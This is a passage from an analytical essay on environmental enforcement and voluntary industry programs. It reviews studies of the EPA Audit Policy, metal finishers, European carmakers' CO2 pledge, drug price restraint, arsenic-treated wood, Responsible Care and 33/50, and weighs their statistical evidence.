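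One possible reason for this pattern is that the formula for relief favors paperwork violations, as the GTE case shows. Pfaff and colleagues had figures for the economic benefit in only seven other cases, and in five of them it was 2 percent of the fine or less. This fits the explanation, but the sample is very small. Another possible reason, the exclusion of violations that cause serious harm, seems less important because the EPA rarely invoked it, although some firms with serious violations may not have bothered to apply.

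The rules on monitoring probably matter too, because air and water laws already require many firms to measure and report their emissions, and a violation found that way did not qualify for the discount. Pfaff and colleagues doubt that this explains everything. The EPA's ordinary cases include many emissions violations, so the required monitoring evidently misses some that firms could find and disclose.

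They also suggest that some firms may report trivial violations to distract the agency from serious ones. Staff dealing with 600 missing forms have less time to inspect smokestacks. They offer no evidence that firms do this, but if many did, the policy could make enforcement worse.

### Who improves

A firm that disclosed a violation also committed itself to further self-policing. Short and Toffel (2010) asked which firms kept that commitment. They followed industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, and compared those that had made the commitment with matched controls that had not. One of their measures was whether inspectors found any violations at a later inspection.

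The table gives their odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means clean inspections became more likely relative to the controls. The last column converts each ratio into a percentage, assuming that 69 percent of inspections would have been clean anyway. The 69 percent is the study's starting figure for heavily inspected industries. The table applies it to the other groups only to make the ratios easier to compare.

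| Facilities that committed to self-policing | Odds ratio for a clean inspection | Statistically significant? | Clean inspections, up from 69% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explicit threat | 3.07 | Yes | 87% |
| Explicit threat | 1.43 | No | 76% |
| Heavily inspected facility | 2.84 | Yes | 86% |
| Less inspected facility | 1.76 | No | 80% |
| Heavily inspected industry | 12.97 | Yes | 97% |

In heavily inspected industries, the estimated share of inspections that found no violations rose from 69.0 to 96.7 percent. Short and Toffel conclude that firms are more likely to keep their commitments when regulators closely watch both them and their competitors, which directly supports the weak claim.

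Firms with poor compliance records that committed to self-police improved more slowly than their matched controls, which had made no commitment. Their promises look symbolic, though some firms may have tried and lacked the skill or money to succeed.

The rows on explicit threats show a clear improvement only among firms that had committed themselves without a warning. Explicit threats apparently didn't help, although routine surveillance apparently did. This is hard to explain if firms simply respond to the expected penalty for a violation, because a direct warning makes punishment seem more likely and should have strengthened their resolve.

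### Did the threats crowd out good motives?

Short and Toffel explain this result by normative motivations, their term for a firm's own wish to do the right thing. They argue that some forms of enforcement support these motives and others undermine them. Crowding out occurs when a penalty or reward for a behavior weakens such a motive. A manager who set up audits because she thought they were right may, after a threatening letter, come to see them as a way to avoid a fine and do only what the letter requires.

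Routine inspection need not have this effect, because inspectors aren't accusing any particular firm. It may even support good motives, since a firm that pays for honest audits can be more confident that its competitors aren't saving money by breaking the law. This would fit both the strong result for heavily inspected industries and Ayres and Braithwaite's advice to keep the threat of punishment real but in the background.

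But compliance records don't show why managers acted, and other explanations, such as a selection effect, fit the same records. Suppose 10 of 100 firms would disclose without any warning, and all 10 would improve. If the agency threatens all 100, the same 10 disclose, along with 30 reluctant firms, of which only 6 improve. The threat raises the number of firms that improve from 10 to 16 without weakening anyone's motives. But the success rate among disclosing firms falls from 100 to 40 percent, so a study of those firms alone would make the threat look harmful.

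The content of a warning could also matter. Toffel and Short describe EPA programs that urged facilities in a particular region or industry to re-examine their compliance on one regulatory issue. A firm asked to re-examine its chemical inventory might audit only that. Later air inspections would then find no fewer violations, even if the firm had done everything the agency asked.

The estimates are also imprecise, because the explicit-threat group had only 66 firms. Suppose each of these firms had one inspection before its commitment and one after, 69 percent of the first inspections were clean, and the odds of a clean inspection then rose by a factor of 1.43. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that would fit such data, would run from about 0.7 to 3.1. This range includes 1, which means no change, so the increase would not be statistically significant. It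 also includes 3.07, the estimate for firms without an explicit threat. More inspections per firm would narrow the range, and uncertainty about the control group would widen it.

Two results do not necessarily differ just because one is statistically significant and the other is not. Showing that explicit threats made commitments less effective would require a direct test of the difference between 3.07 and 1.43. The data are consistent with explicit threats making commitments somewhat less effective or having no effect.

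The same objection applies to surveillance. The estimates for more and less inspected facilities, 2.84 and 1.76, are closer together than those for firms with and without a threat. Clean inspections can be observed only where inspections take place, so rarely inspected facilities supply less data, which alone makes a significant result harder to obtain for them. The evidence that surveillance matters therefore rests more on the very large estimate for heavily inspected industries than on the comparison between individual facilities.

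The EPA could settle much of this with an experiment in which it chose at random which firms to warn. Researchers could then compare later inspections at all warned and all unwarned firms, whether or not they disclosed anything. This would remove the selection effect and measure how many firms a threat improves in total, which is what a regulator most wants to know.

Even if crowding out is real, it would not refute the strong claim, because the study compares different ways of applying pressure to firms that all still faced the background threat of inspections and penalties under the Clean Air Act.

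### Fewer inspections as a reward

Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (working paper 2008, journal article 2011) also examines how regulators treat firms that disclose violations. The EPA never promised participants fewer inspections, and officials disagreed about what a disclosure meant. One inspector told Toffel and Short that she would be less suspicious of a firm that confessed, while another said he would be more suspicious, because a facility that makes mistakes in one area is probably making them in others.

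The working paper covers 19,986 facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, of which 688 had disclosed violations. Toffel and Short matched each disclosing facility with others in the same industry that had exactly the same numbers of inspections and violations and the same record of enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. They then counted accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from a ruptured tank. Accidental releases are a reasonable test of self-policing because regular audits should reveal worn equipment and untrained staff before an accident happens.

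After disclosing, facilities had 20 percent fewer accidental releases than expected from the comparison group, or about 0.35 fewer a year, compared with an earlier average of 1.7. Inspections of facilities that disclosed fell by 17 percent. The two groups had followed similar trends on both measures before disclosure, which makes the comparison more trustworthy.

Both changes depended on the facility's compliance record. Toffel and Short counted a record as clean if regulators had not cited the facility for a violation in the year of disclosure or the two years before it.

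| After disclosure, relative to similar facilities | Clean record | Poor record |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental releases | 23% fewer | 7% fewer, not significant |
| Inspections | 23% fewer | No significant change |

In this case, Toffel and Short tested the differences directly. If a facility's record made no difference, a gap in releases this large would arise by chance about 6 times in 100, and a gap in inspections as large as the one they found about 2 times in 100. The evidence is therefore suggestive for releases and stronger for inspections.

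The abstract of the 2011 version is more favorable. Toffel and Short report that firms that disclosed violations and committed to self-policing improved both their compliance and their environmental performance, and that the relief they received therefore seems warranted. They make no exception for firms with poor records. In the working paper, those firms showed no clear improvement, and in the 2010 study they fell behind their controls. Both findings count against treating every disclosure as a sign of good behavior.

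An agency deciding whom to inspect doesn't need to know whether self-policing caused the improvement. Some facilities may have hired a better manager, who reported an old violation and also replaced the leaking tanks. The agency could still treat the disclosure as a sign that the facility was becoming safer, even though disclosing didn't make it safer. Concluding that the policy itself reduces accidents requires assuming that the matched facilities were equally likely to get such a manager, which past inspection records cannot establish.

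In the 2010 findings, firms kept their commitments best where inspectors visited often, but regulators respond to a disclosure by visiting less. Innes and Sam found that regulators also rewarded participants in the 33/50 program with lighter scrutiny. If firms follow through because they are inspected often, this reward may gradually remove their reason to do so.

Rewarding self-reporting with fewer inspections is riskier under the Audit Policy than in Kaplow and Shavell's model. In the model, a firm that confesses has admitted its only violation, so the agency can safely skip inspecting it. A real firm may confess to a missing form but not to an illegal discharge. If the agency then inspects the firm less, it is less likely to detect the discharge. Using the earlier figures, cutting a 20 percent chance of detection by 17 percent, to 16.6 percent, lowers the expected fine from $20,000 to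 $16,600, so a firm that would have confessed to its next violation and paid $18,000 now keeps quiet.

Toffel and Short discuss a model by Maxwell and Decker in which offering a firm fewer inspections as a reward does work. The firm invests in monitoring itself, its compliance improves, and the regulator keeps its promise. But in the model, the regulator can see exactly how much the firm has invested. A real agency seldom can, so it needs some inspections to find out which firms deserve fewer.

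The cuts in inspections may have been too small to do damage. After a 17 percent cut, a facility that received two inspections a year would still receive about 1.7, so it would remain under regular surveillance. Inspecting one facility less often also hardly changes how closely regulators watch its industry, and industry-wide surveillance was associated with the largest improvement in the 2010 study. In the working paper, facilities with clean records had both fewer inspections and fewer accidental releases during a follow-up of up to five years after disclosure.

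That last finding is reassuring, but facilities report their own accidental releases, and a firm that expects fewer inspections may also worry less about leaving one out. Budget pressure is behind the relief, as about half the states told the EPA that they lacked the resources for the inspections they had committed to. An agency short of resources could still randomly inspect some of the firms that have disclosed, which would preserve part of the threat and show whether those firms deserved the relief.

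## Voluntary programs under the threat of a new law

A firm that uses the Audit Policy can look up the penalty for its violation, but a firm that fears a new law has to guess whether it will pass, when, and how strict it will be. If the firm joins a voluntary program and then pollutes less, the program may have helped, or the firm may have been preparing for the law and would have cut its emissions anyway. To separate these effects, a researcher needs data on firms that faced the threat but did not join, and a way to identify which firms the law threatened most.

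### American metal finishers

Metal finishers coat and treat metal parts, for example by electroplating them. In 1995 the EPA proposed to limit the pollutants in their wastewater, as part of a rule for makers of metal products and machinery. While that proposal was pending, the agency and several trade associations worked out the Strategic Goals Program, which they launched at the end of 1997. Members promised to meet seven goals by 2002, including a 90 percent cut in releases of organic toxic chemicals and a 25 percent cut in energy use. In return they got free environmental audits, technical advice and interns to help with the program's paperwork. The EPA measured progress from 1992, so a firm could count cuts it had made years before the program existed. By the end, 550 facilities had joined.

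The EPA proposed a stricter version of the rule in 2001. Two years later it exempted metal finishers altogether because its analysis showed that half of the industry's job shops would close. The exemption ended a threat that had been real for about eight years.

Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2009), in *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers*, compared 65 members of the program with 134 facilities that never joined. They left out facilities that joined in 2000 or 2001, which had little time to make changes before the program ended. Between 1995 and 2003, average air emissions fell by 7 percent among members and by 56 percent among non-members. This comparison may understate the program's effect because a few very large polluters dominate the non-members' average. In 1996, the dirtiest fifth of non-members emitted about 39,000 pounds each, twice as much as the dirtiest fifth of members.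 A dirty plant can usually find cheap cuts that a clean plant has already made.

Brouhle and colleagues measured the percentage change in each facility's emissions and adjusted for its initial emissions, size, location and inspection record. They also worried that facilities already planning to cut emissions might be the ones that joined. So instead of using actual membership, they estimated each facility's probability of joining from characteristics such as its trade association membership and local donations to environmental groups, and tested whether facilities with a higher probability cut emissions more.

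They measured the threat to a facility as the share of its air emissions that consisted of chemicals the proposed rule would cover. A facility whose share fell had become less vulnerable to the rule. They used air emissions even though the rule concerned water, because nearly 90 percent of the facilities reported no releases to surface water, and the same solvents, acids and metals tend to end up in both.

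The table converts their main estimates into changes in a facility's total air emissions.

| | Whole period, 1995–96 to 2002–03 | Early, to 1999–2000 | Late, from 1999–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of joining 10 points higher | 13% lower, not significant | 21% higher | 26% lower |
| Share of emissions under threat falls by 10 points | 27% lower | 34% lower | 18% lower |

Over the whole period, the threat measure was associated with lower emissions in every version of the analysis, while participation had no statistically significant effect in any. Brouhle and colleagues also found that the threat measure didn't matter more for facilities that were likely to join, so the relationship seems to have been about the same for members and non-members.

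That last test bears on the weak claim. If the threat had made the program work better at individual facilities, likely members with the most to fear should have improved the most. The test found no sign that they did. The threat may well have led metal finishers to pollute less, but apparently not by making the program more effective.

When the results are split by period, likely members cut emissions less than others at first and more later, and the two effects roughly cancel out. The later improvement coincides with the stricter proposal of 2001, and Brouhle and colleagues suggest that members may have been trying to show regulators that the rule was unnecessary. It also coincides with the program's 2002 deadline and with the years when members would have begun to benefit from the technical advice. When the analysis covers only emissions from chimneys and vents, the early difference is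 no longer significant and the later one is weaker.

The finding of no significant effect is also imprecise. For a facility 10 percentage points more likely to join, the 95 percent confidence interval for the whole period runs from 27 percent lower emissions to 4 percent higher, so the program could have reduced emissions by a fair amount without this study detecting it.

### How much of the improvement was due to the threat?

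The measure of the threat has a more serious problem, because it comes from the same emissions data as the result it is meant to explain. If a facility emits 50 pounds of threatened chemicals and 50 pounds of others, and it cuts the threatened chemicals by 20 pounds for any reason, its total falls by 20 percent and the threatened share falls from 50 to 37.5 percent. The two numbers would move together even if the manager did not know about the proposed rule.

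The result means that changes in the threatened chemicals drove the changes in total emissions. A facility that cut only its other chemicals would show the opposite pattern. A credible threat would produce this result, but so would a cheaper substitute for one of the threatened chemicals, or customers who stopped ordering a particular kind of plating. Brouhle and colleagues had no data on production, so they could not tell whether a facility had become cleaner or had lost business.

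The effect is also modest. The threatened share fell by only 3 percentage points on average, which corresponds to about a 9 percent fall in emissions. The threat could still explain the remaining improvement, because a proposed rule may put pressure on a whole industry, including facilities with few of the listed chemicals. But Brouhle and colleagues point out that their measure captures only each facility's own vulnerability. Detecting an industry-wide effect would require comparing the industry with a similar one that faced no such rule.

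Inspections from before the program began provide better evidence that pressure mattered. Facilities that inspectors visited more often in 1995 and 1996 later made larger cuts, and this result was significant in three of the four main versions of the analysis. It agrees with Short and Toffel's finding that surveillance is associated with better conduct, though inspectors may have chosen to visit facilities that had more to clean up.

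Nobody knows whether the industry's voluntary effort helped to avert the rule. The EPA gave the cost of compliance as its reason for the exemption. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of EPA Voluntary Programs* (Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton, 2007), an earlier version of the study, quotes the metal finishers' trade association calling the exemption "the achievement of a generation". The quotation shows how seriously the industry took the threat, which the emissions data cannot show.

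### European carmakers

The threat behind the carmakers' agreement of 1998 was too weak to produce the promised result, and the government later carried it out. IEMA's *Carmakers under pressure to speed up CO2 cuts* (2005) describes the promise as a way to avoid European legislation. According to DieselNet's *EU*, a summary of the terms, the European manufacturers' association promised to cut the average new car's emissions by 25 percent, from 186 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometer in 1995 to 140 in 2008. Japanese and Korean manufacturers accepted the same target for 2009.

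IEMA reports that the average had fallen by almost 12 percent by 2003. Carmakers would have had to double this rate of about 1.6 percent a year to reach 140 on time. Just Auto's *Belgium*, a trade-press report from about this time, quotes a European Commission source who expected a result of 145 to 148. The source said the coming failure was common knowledge within the Commission but "politically incorrect" to mention. The average new car sold in 2008 emitted about 154 grams, more than the source had predicted.

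Carmakers may have doubted that a law would follow. No one seems to have measured what they believed, but officials who would admit only anonymously that the target was out of reach can't have seemed eager to punish anyone for missing it. The agreement's design is another possible explanation. Each association had to meet its target collectively, and Curtis, in *For once, some good news about car makers and CO2*, an editorial for the campaign group Transport & Environment, complains that no individual brand was responsible and that failure brought no punishment. As in Dawson and Segerson's model, a carmaker could have been certain that a law was coming and still have left the expensive work to its competitors.

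The Commission announced in 2007 that it would propose binding limits. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) set a target of 130 grams for the average new car, to be met through better vehicle technology. Each manufacturer had its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars, and paid a penalty if it missed that target. In the early years, a company whose average was 5 grams over its target owed €235 for every new car it registered.

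Official emissions then fell by about 3.5 percent a year from 2008 to 2015, compared with about 1.4 percent a year from 1995 to 2008. The average in 2015 was about 120 grams. Some of the faster decline had causes other than the law. Transport & Environment's *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) attributes the fuel-saving models that carmakers introduced in 2008 to the coming law, record oil prices, and new car taxes based on carbon dioxide emissions.

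The law's influence is easier to see in the years that followed. The official average fell to about 118 grams in 2016, a year after the 130-gram target took full effect. Carmakers were then well below the limit, and the average rose slightly, to about 122 in 2019. In 2020, when a much stricter target of 95 grams began to apply, it dropped to about 108 as carmakers sold far more electric cars. Subsidies for electric cars also contributed, but carmakers seem to have timed their effort to the deadline.

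These figures come from an official laboratory test and exaggerate the improvement on the road. The voluntary agreement had also used such a test (European Commission, 2010). Researchers who compared the official figures with drivers' fuel records found that cars emitted roughly 10 percent more on the road than in the laboratory in the early 2000s, and roughly 40 percent more by the mid-2010s.

The official average fell from about 170 grams in 2001 to 120 in 2015, or by 29 percent. Adding 10 percent to the first figure and 40 percent to the second, to account for the gap between test and road emissions, gives roughly 187 and 168 grams, a fall of only 10 percent. About two-thirds of the official improvement therefore did not occur on the road. Much of the gap opened after 2008, when a good test result had become worth a great deal of money. The law worked better than the voluntary promise,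 but because its penalties depended on test results, it also rewarded carmakers for improving those results whether or not emissions on the road fell.

### Drug prices during the health reform debate

The threat to American drug companies rose and faded within about two years, so researchers can see what firms did after it passed. Ellison and Wolfram (2006) trace the episode in *Coordinating on Lower Prices*. Bill Clinton campaigned on health care reform in 1992. In early 1993, leaks suggested that his task force, led by Hillary Clinton, would propose controls on drug prices. During the year that the task force and the administration spent preparing the plan, drug company shares lost more than 40 percent of their value relative to the market by one measure. The plan the president presented in September contained no price controls, and Congress shelved it a year later.

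The drug company Merck promised in 1990 to raise its prices no faster than inflation. No other major company joined it until the health care reform debate began. By March 1993, nine companies including Merck had made the pledge, and 12 more followed that year. No company could avert price controls alone, because the industry was so fragmented that it took more than 20 companies to account for three-quarters of sales. The industry's trade association therefore asked the Justice Department for permission to enforce the pledge, with independent audits and rules for dealing with companies that broke it. The department refused on October 1, 1993, because competitors may not normally agree on prices.

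Ellison and Wolfram found that many companies had coordinated anyway. They examined the list prices of 106 top-selling drugs, counting each strength and package size separately. Of the 162 prices that changed in the six months to October 1993, 82 rose by almost exactly 4.2 percent. Nothing as striking happened in any of the other 14 half-years they studied. The 4.2 percent figure is odd because general inflation had been below 4 percent since 1991. The only match they found for it was the rise in drug producers' prices during 1992, which the head of the trade association had mentioned in a speech.

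To find out whether political pressure explained this, they compared companies with more and less to lose. Companies that earned much of their revenue from drugs for the elderly had more to lose, because the government could have controlled prices through Medicare. These companies were more likely to settle on 4.2 percent in 1993, but in the same months of 1992 they had been more likely to exceed it. A permanent difference between the companies could not explain this change. But the 1993 result is only weakly significant, and it disappears in one version of the analysis. A second measure of vulnerability, the years left on a company's patents, did not predict coordination.

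Buyers benefited less than one would expect from the list prices. Ellison and Wolfram also had data on what wholesale buyers paid for antibiotics after discounts. Changes in these prices became more uniform in 1993, especially at the more exposed companies, but they did not cluster around one number. Companies may have found it hard to coordinate thousands of negotiated discounts, or they may have cared most about the published prices, which politicians could see, much as carmakers cared about the official test.

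Ellison and Wolfram found little evidence that the most exposed companies raised prices to catch up after the plan failed in 1994, as they should have if only fear of price controls had been holding prices down. The restraint may have outlasted the threat because a sudden jump in prices would have revived the political argument. Much of the slowdown may also have had nothing to do with politics. Price growth fell across the industry in the early 1990s, and Ellison and Wolfram acknowledge that changes in the market or in demand could account for the overall trend. Their comparison between companies shows that politics affected how some firms set their prices, but it can't show how much of the slowdown politics caused.

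### Arsenic in treated wood

For decades, American manufacturers protected outdoor timber from rot with chromated copper arsenate (CCA), a compound that contains arsenic. From 1975 to 2004, wood preservation accounted for close to 90 percent of the arsenic used in the United States. In early 2002, the EPA announced that the makers of CCA had asked it to end their permission to sell the compound for most residential uses, such as decks and playground equipment, at the end of 2003. They could still sell it for other uses, such as utility poles.

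Hsueh (2012), in *Private Regulation on the Environment*, estimates that this agreement reduced arsenic use by about 75 percent, to levels last seen in the 1920s. Her model compares four industries that used arsenic between 1975 and 2004 and controls for earlier regulations, economic growth and media attention. The size of the estimate is plausible because the agreement covered a large part of the main user's arsenic use. But the estimate rests on only two years of data, 2003 and 2004, from a single industry, and the cancellation took effect on the last day of 2003. It would also include the effect of anything else that changed the wood industry's arsenic use in those years.

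Hsueh also interviewed about 15 people from government, industry and environmental groups to find out why the manufacturers gave in. The EPA had begun a routine review of CCA in 1998 and had taken no formal action against it. Environmental groups then turned the review into a public argument about children's exposure to arsenic on playgrounds, and petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission to ban the treated wood in playground equipment. Hsueh concludes that the industry acted because of the threat of future regulation, competition within the industry and the existence of an arsenic-free substitute.

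The sequence of events suggests that having a substitute was not enough by itself. One of the three CCA manufacturers had sold an arsenic-free preservative since 1996, but it cost more and attracted few customers. It attracted more after the company began to promote it and a large wood treater in Wisconsin switched. The treater's president told Hsueh that he wanted to reduce his company's exposure to any future hazardous-waste rules, and that customers had reported arsenic poisoning after building decks. So the prospect of regulation influenced him, but he also had reasons to switch that did not depend on it.

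The threat might not have been enough without the substitute either. The manufacturer that already sold an alternative stood to gain from a ban, and it quietly gave the campaigners information while its two competitors defended CCA at public hearings. The form of the agreement then prevented free riding, because once the EPA canceled the registrations, no manufacturer could undercut the others by continuing to sell CCA for decks. The companies had volunteered to stop, but the cancellation made their commitment legally binding, which the European carmakers' commitment was not.

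### Timing, belief and cost

The cost of complying with a law can change the probability that it is adopted, although the standard bargaining model treats the two as separate. Metal finishers had every reason to fear a rule that would have closed half of their job shops, but the EPA decided not to impose it because of those closures. The arsenic-free preservative made compliance cheaper, and it also made a ban more credible because the industry could no longer argue that the country had to choose between arsenic and rotting timber. Hsueh credits both the threat and the substitute, but they may not be entirely separate causes, since the substitute helped make the threat credible.

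How long a threat has to last depends on what firms must do. A drug company can change a list price in a day, so a threat of a year or two was enough to affect prices. Carmakers need years to develop a new model, so they have little reason to start if the threat may fade before the model goes on sale. Where the prospect of a law shifts quickly, as it has for AI companies, it is more likely to produce quick, visible changes than ones that require long investment.

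The hardest thing to establish is whether firms believed the threat. The fall in drug company shares is the best evidence in any of these cases, because investors lost money by acting on their estimate of the danger. For the carmakers, the only evidence of disbelief is that they missed their target. Relying on that risks circular reasoning, because if a threat counts as credible only when firms respond to it, no evidence could show that credible threats fail.

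It is also unclear how long the improvements last once a threat is gone. Drug prices did not obviously rebound, and the makers of CCA could not easily reverse a canceled registration. The metal finishers would be a better test, because they escaped the rule entirely and nothing binding replaced it. But Brouhle and colleagues' data end in 2003, the year of the exemption, so they cannot show whether emissions rose again afterward.

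## Programs without penalties: Responsible Care and 33/50

The carmakers and metal finishers were each trying to avoid a particular law. Two American programs from about 1990 were not tied to any such law, and neither punished companies that fell short. Responsible Care was the chemical industry's own code of conduct, and 33/50 was the EPA's request that manufacturers cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. These programs come closer to testing the strong claim that voluntary programs do nothing without a credible threat. But their members still faced a background threat, because they had to obey the Clean Air Act, and in 1990 Congress ordered the EPA to write stricter rules under it for hazardous air pollutants.

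### What Responsible Care asked of its members

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox (2000) report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that favorable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so no company could repair its reputation alone. The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

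The program's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. One code required members to keep reducing their waste and releases but did not specify by how much. King and Lenox note that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year in a report that its chief executive signed. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled any.

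### Members improved more slowly

King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox took emissions figures from the Toxics Release Inventory and weighted them by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. On this measure, a plant improves only if it gets cleaner faster than similar plants.

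Members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was statistically significant when King and Lenox compared firms with one another, but not when they compared each firm with itself over time. The second comparison relies only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox describe the evidence for slower improvement as weak, and are more confident that the program did not make members improve faster.

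Their before-and-after comparison is more informative. Between the late 1980s and the years after 1990, the yearly rate at which firms cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 points among members. This gap remained significant even when they compared each firm with itself over time.

King and Lenox suggest that the program may have led non-members to improve more than members, perhaps by drawing critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members understates the program's benefit to the public, although the improvement came from companies that had made no commitments.

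### Selection or free riding?

Companies with higher emissions than similar firms were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, as were companies in dirtier branches of the industry. King and Lenox explain that dirtier companies gain most from sharing the association's good name, because membership makes it harder for outsiders to tell good performers from bad. If these companies would have improved slowly anyway, the poor result is a selection effect and the program did no harm.

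However, dirtier firms in the study generally improved faster, probably because they still had cheap ways to cut pollution, and King and Lenox adjusted for this. Selection can therefore explain members' slow improvement only if they had some difficulty besides a dirty record, such as a production process that was unusually hard to clean up.

The alternative explanation is free riding. Because critics leave members alone, a company that joins spends less on pollution control than it would have outside the program.

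To separate the two explanations, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the pollution of the plant they were studying. Economists call such a reason an instrument. Suppose Dow Chemical owns plants in New Jersey and Louisiana, and local pressure in New Jersey makes the program more attractive to Dow. The Louisiana plant is then in the program because of events in New Jersey, so if it pollutes more than similar plants of non-members, the reason is not that its own pollution problems led Dow to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also used membership of the association before 1989, when companies joined for lobbying and publicity and had not yet promised to reduce pollution.

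In the version published in 2013, they followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to similar plants owned by non-members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of that decline. They find this increase even after correcting for selection, which suggests free riding.

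The correction depends on assumptions that no test can prove. If Dow develops a cleaner process in New Jersey and then uses it in Louisiana, pressure in one place affects pollution in the other, and the instrument fails. Companies that joined a lobbying group early may also have differed from the rest in ways that affected their later emissions. But this problem would have to be large to make a worthwhile reduction look like a 15.9 percent increase. King and Lenox reached a similar conclusion by a different method, so the evidence that the early program failed to reduce pollution is fairly strong.

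### Outside certification and accidents

Until 2002, the association did not require outside checks of members' self-assessments. It later required members to obtain certification from independent auditors. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger limit their conclusion to the program before this change. The requirement made it harder for companies to sign the code and ignore it, and it gave the association independent grounds for disciplining members, which it had lacked.

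Even with certification, a company could pass its audit and emit as much as before, because the codes had never set a level of emissions. McGuire, Hoang and Prakash (2017) point out in *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution* that an outsider can confirm that a company has a management system but can't tell from this how much the system will reduce pollution.

The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, cites its members' low injury rates as a sign that Responsible Care works. Those rates can't show this by themselves, because members are mostly large companies, which may have had better safety departments before the program existed.

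Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that the program did much better on industrial accidents. Again using instrumental variables to compare members with non-members, they estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69 percent reduction. When they instead matched members' plants with similar non-member plants, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, though even this would save about $180 million a year.

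The larger estimate may be too high. For accidents involving process safety or breaches of the codes, the instruments gave an estimated reduction of 5.75 per 100 plants. That is almost twice the estimated reduction in accidents of all kinds, and the two figures cannot both be right for the same plants.

A likely reason for the contrast is that accidents hurt the company itself. An explosion destroys its equipment and may kill its workers, while neighbors bear most of the harm from routine emissions. A company that already wants fewer explosions can benefit from shared advice without a threat. This is some evidence against the strong claim. However, all these plants faced lawsuits and safety regulation, so the program added to an existing threat.

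### What 33/50 asked for

The EPA launched 33/50 in 1991 to cut releases of 17 chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury, by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. The agency eventually invited 10,167 companies, and the 1,294 that joined had produced about 59 percent of the releases in 1990. Participants had to file a plan, and more than 82 percent included a numerical target even though the program did not require one. In return, the EPA offered certificates, publicity and some technical advice.

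The 33/50 program seemed to succeed. Innes and Sam report that releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 52 percent between 1990 and 1996, while releases of other chemicals in the Toxics Release Inventory fell by 25 percent. The Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, was already phasing out two of the 17 because they damage the ozone layer. Excluding those two, releases fell by 45 percent.

The EPA measured progress from 1988, three years before the program began, so companies could count cuts they had already made, which improved the program's headline figure. In Innes and Sam's sample, participants had cut their releases by 18.5 percent between 1988 and 1990, compared with 35.5 percent for non-participants. This is evidence against critics' suspicion that companies joined because they were already close to the goal.

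### Why the studies of 33/50 disagree

Khanna and Damon (1999) credited the program with reducing participants' releases by a little under 19 percent, but Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, concluded that releases fell because of an independent trend. (The Khannas are different economists, Madhu in 1999 and Neha in 2007.) Innes and Sam trace the disagreement to time effects, changes that affect all companies in the same year, such as a new rule or a cheaper solvent. Khanna and Damon left these out, and when Vidovic and Khanna included them, the program's estimated effect disappeared.

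Innes and Sam also allowed for time effects but found a much larger benefit than Khanna and Damon had. They followed 319 companies from 1989 to 1995 and estimated that participation cut releases by more than 45 percent of their 1990 level. They used a statistical correction for the possibility that companies already planning cuts were more likely to join.

The large figure may result partly from measuring releases in pounds. In 1990 the average participant released about 0.90 million pounds, weighted by toxicity, and the average non-participant about 0.12 million. Suppose the program did nothing and every company cut its releases by 40 percent. The average participant would cut 0.36 million pounds and the average non-participant 0.05 million. A method that assumes every company's releases would change by the same number of pounds without the program would count the difference of 0.31 million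 pounds as the program's effect. That is about a third of the average participant's 1990 releases.

Innes and Sam's other adjustments may have removed some of this error, but the gap is smaller in percentage terms. Participants cut their releases by an average of 50 percent between 1991 and 1995, and non-participants cut theirs by 34 percent.

The timing is also puzzling. Between 70 and 85 percent of the estimated effect appeared in 1992, within about a year of companies joining. Some companies may have found quick ways to make cuts once they looked. But redesigning a chemical process usually takes longer, so the early drop could also reflect cuts that companies had planned before the EPA wrote to them.

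Researchers also choose which companies to study, and often use only publicly traded ones because these publish their accounts. The figures in the table come from *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) and are not adjusted for differences between the groups.

| Fall in releases of the 17 chemicals, 1991 to 1995 | Joined | Did not join |
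|---|---|---|
| All companies in the EPA's data | 41.8% | 30.4% |
| Publicly traded companies in the sample | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| All plants of participating companies | 52.3% | 39.5% |
| Plants of participating companies in the sample | 46.3% | 42.8% |

Participants are ahead of nonparticipants by 11 percentage points among all companies, but slightly behind among publicly traded ones. A researcher who starts with only the publicly traded companies therefore has little apparent success to explain.

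The lower half of the table concerns plants because some plants made their own commitments to the EPA in addition to their parent company's. In the 2011 study, Vidovic and Khanna compared 126 plants that made their own commitments with 1,908 that did not, all owned by participating companies. The plants with their own commitments did not cut releases significantly more than the others.

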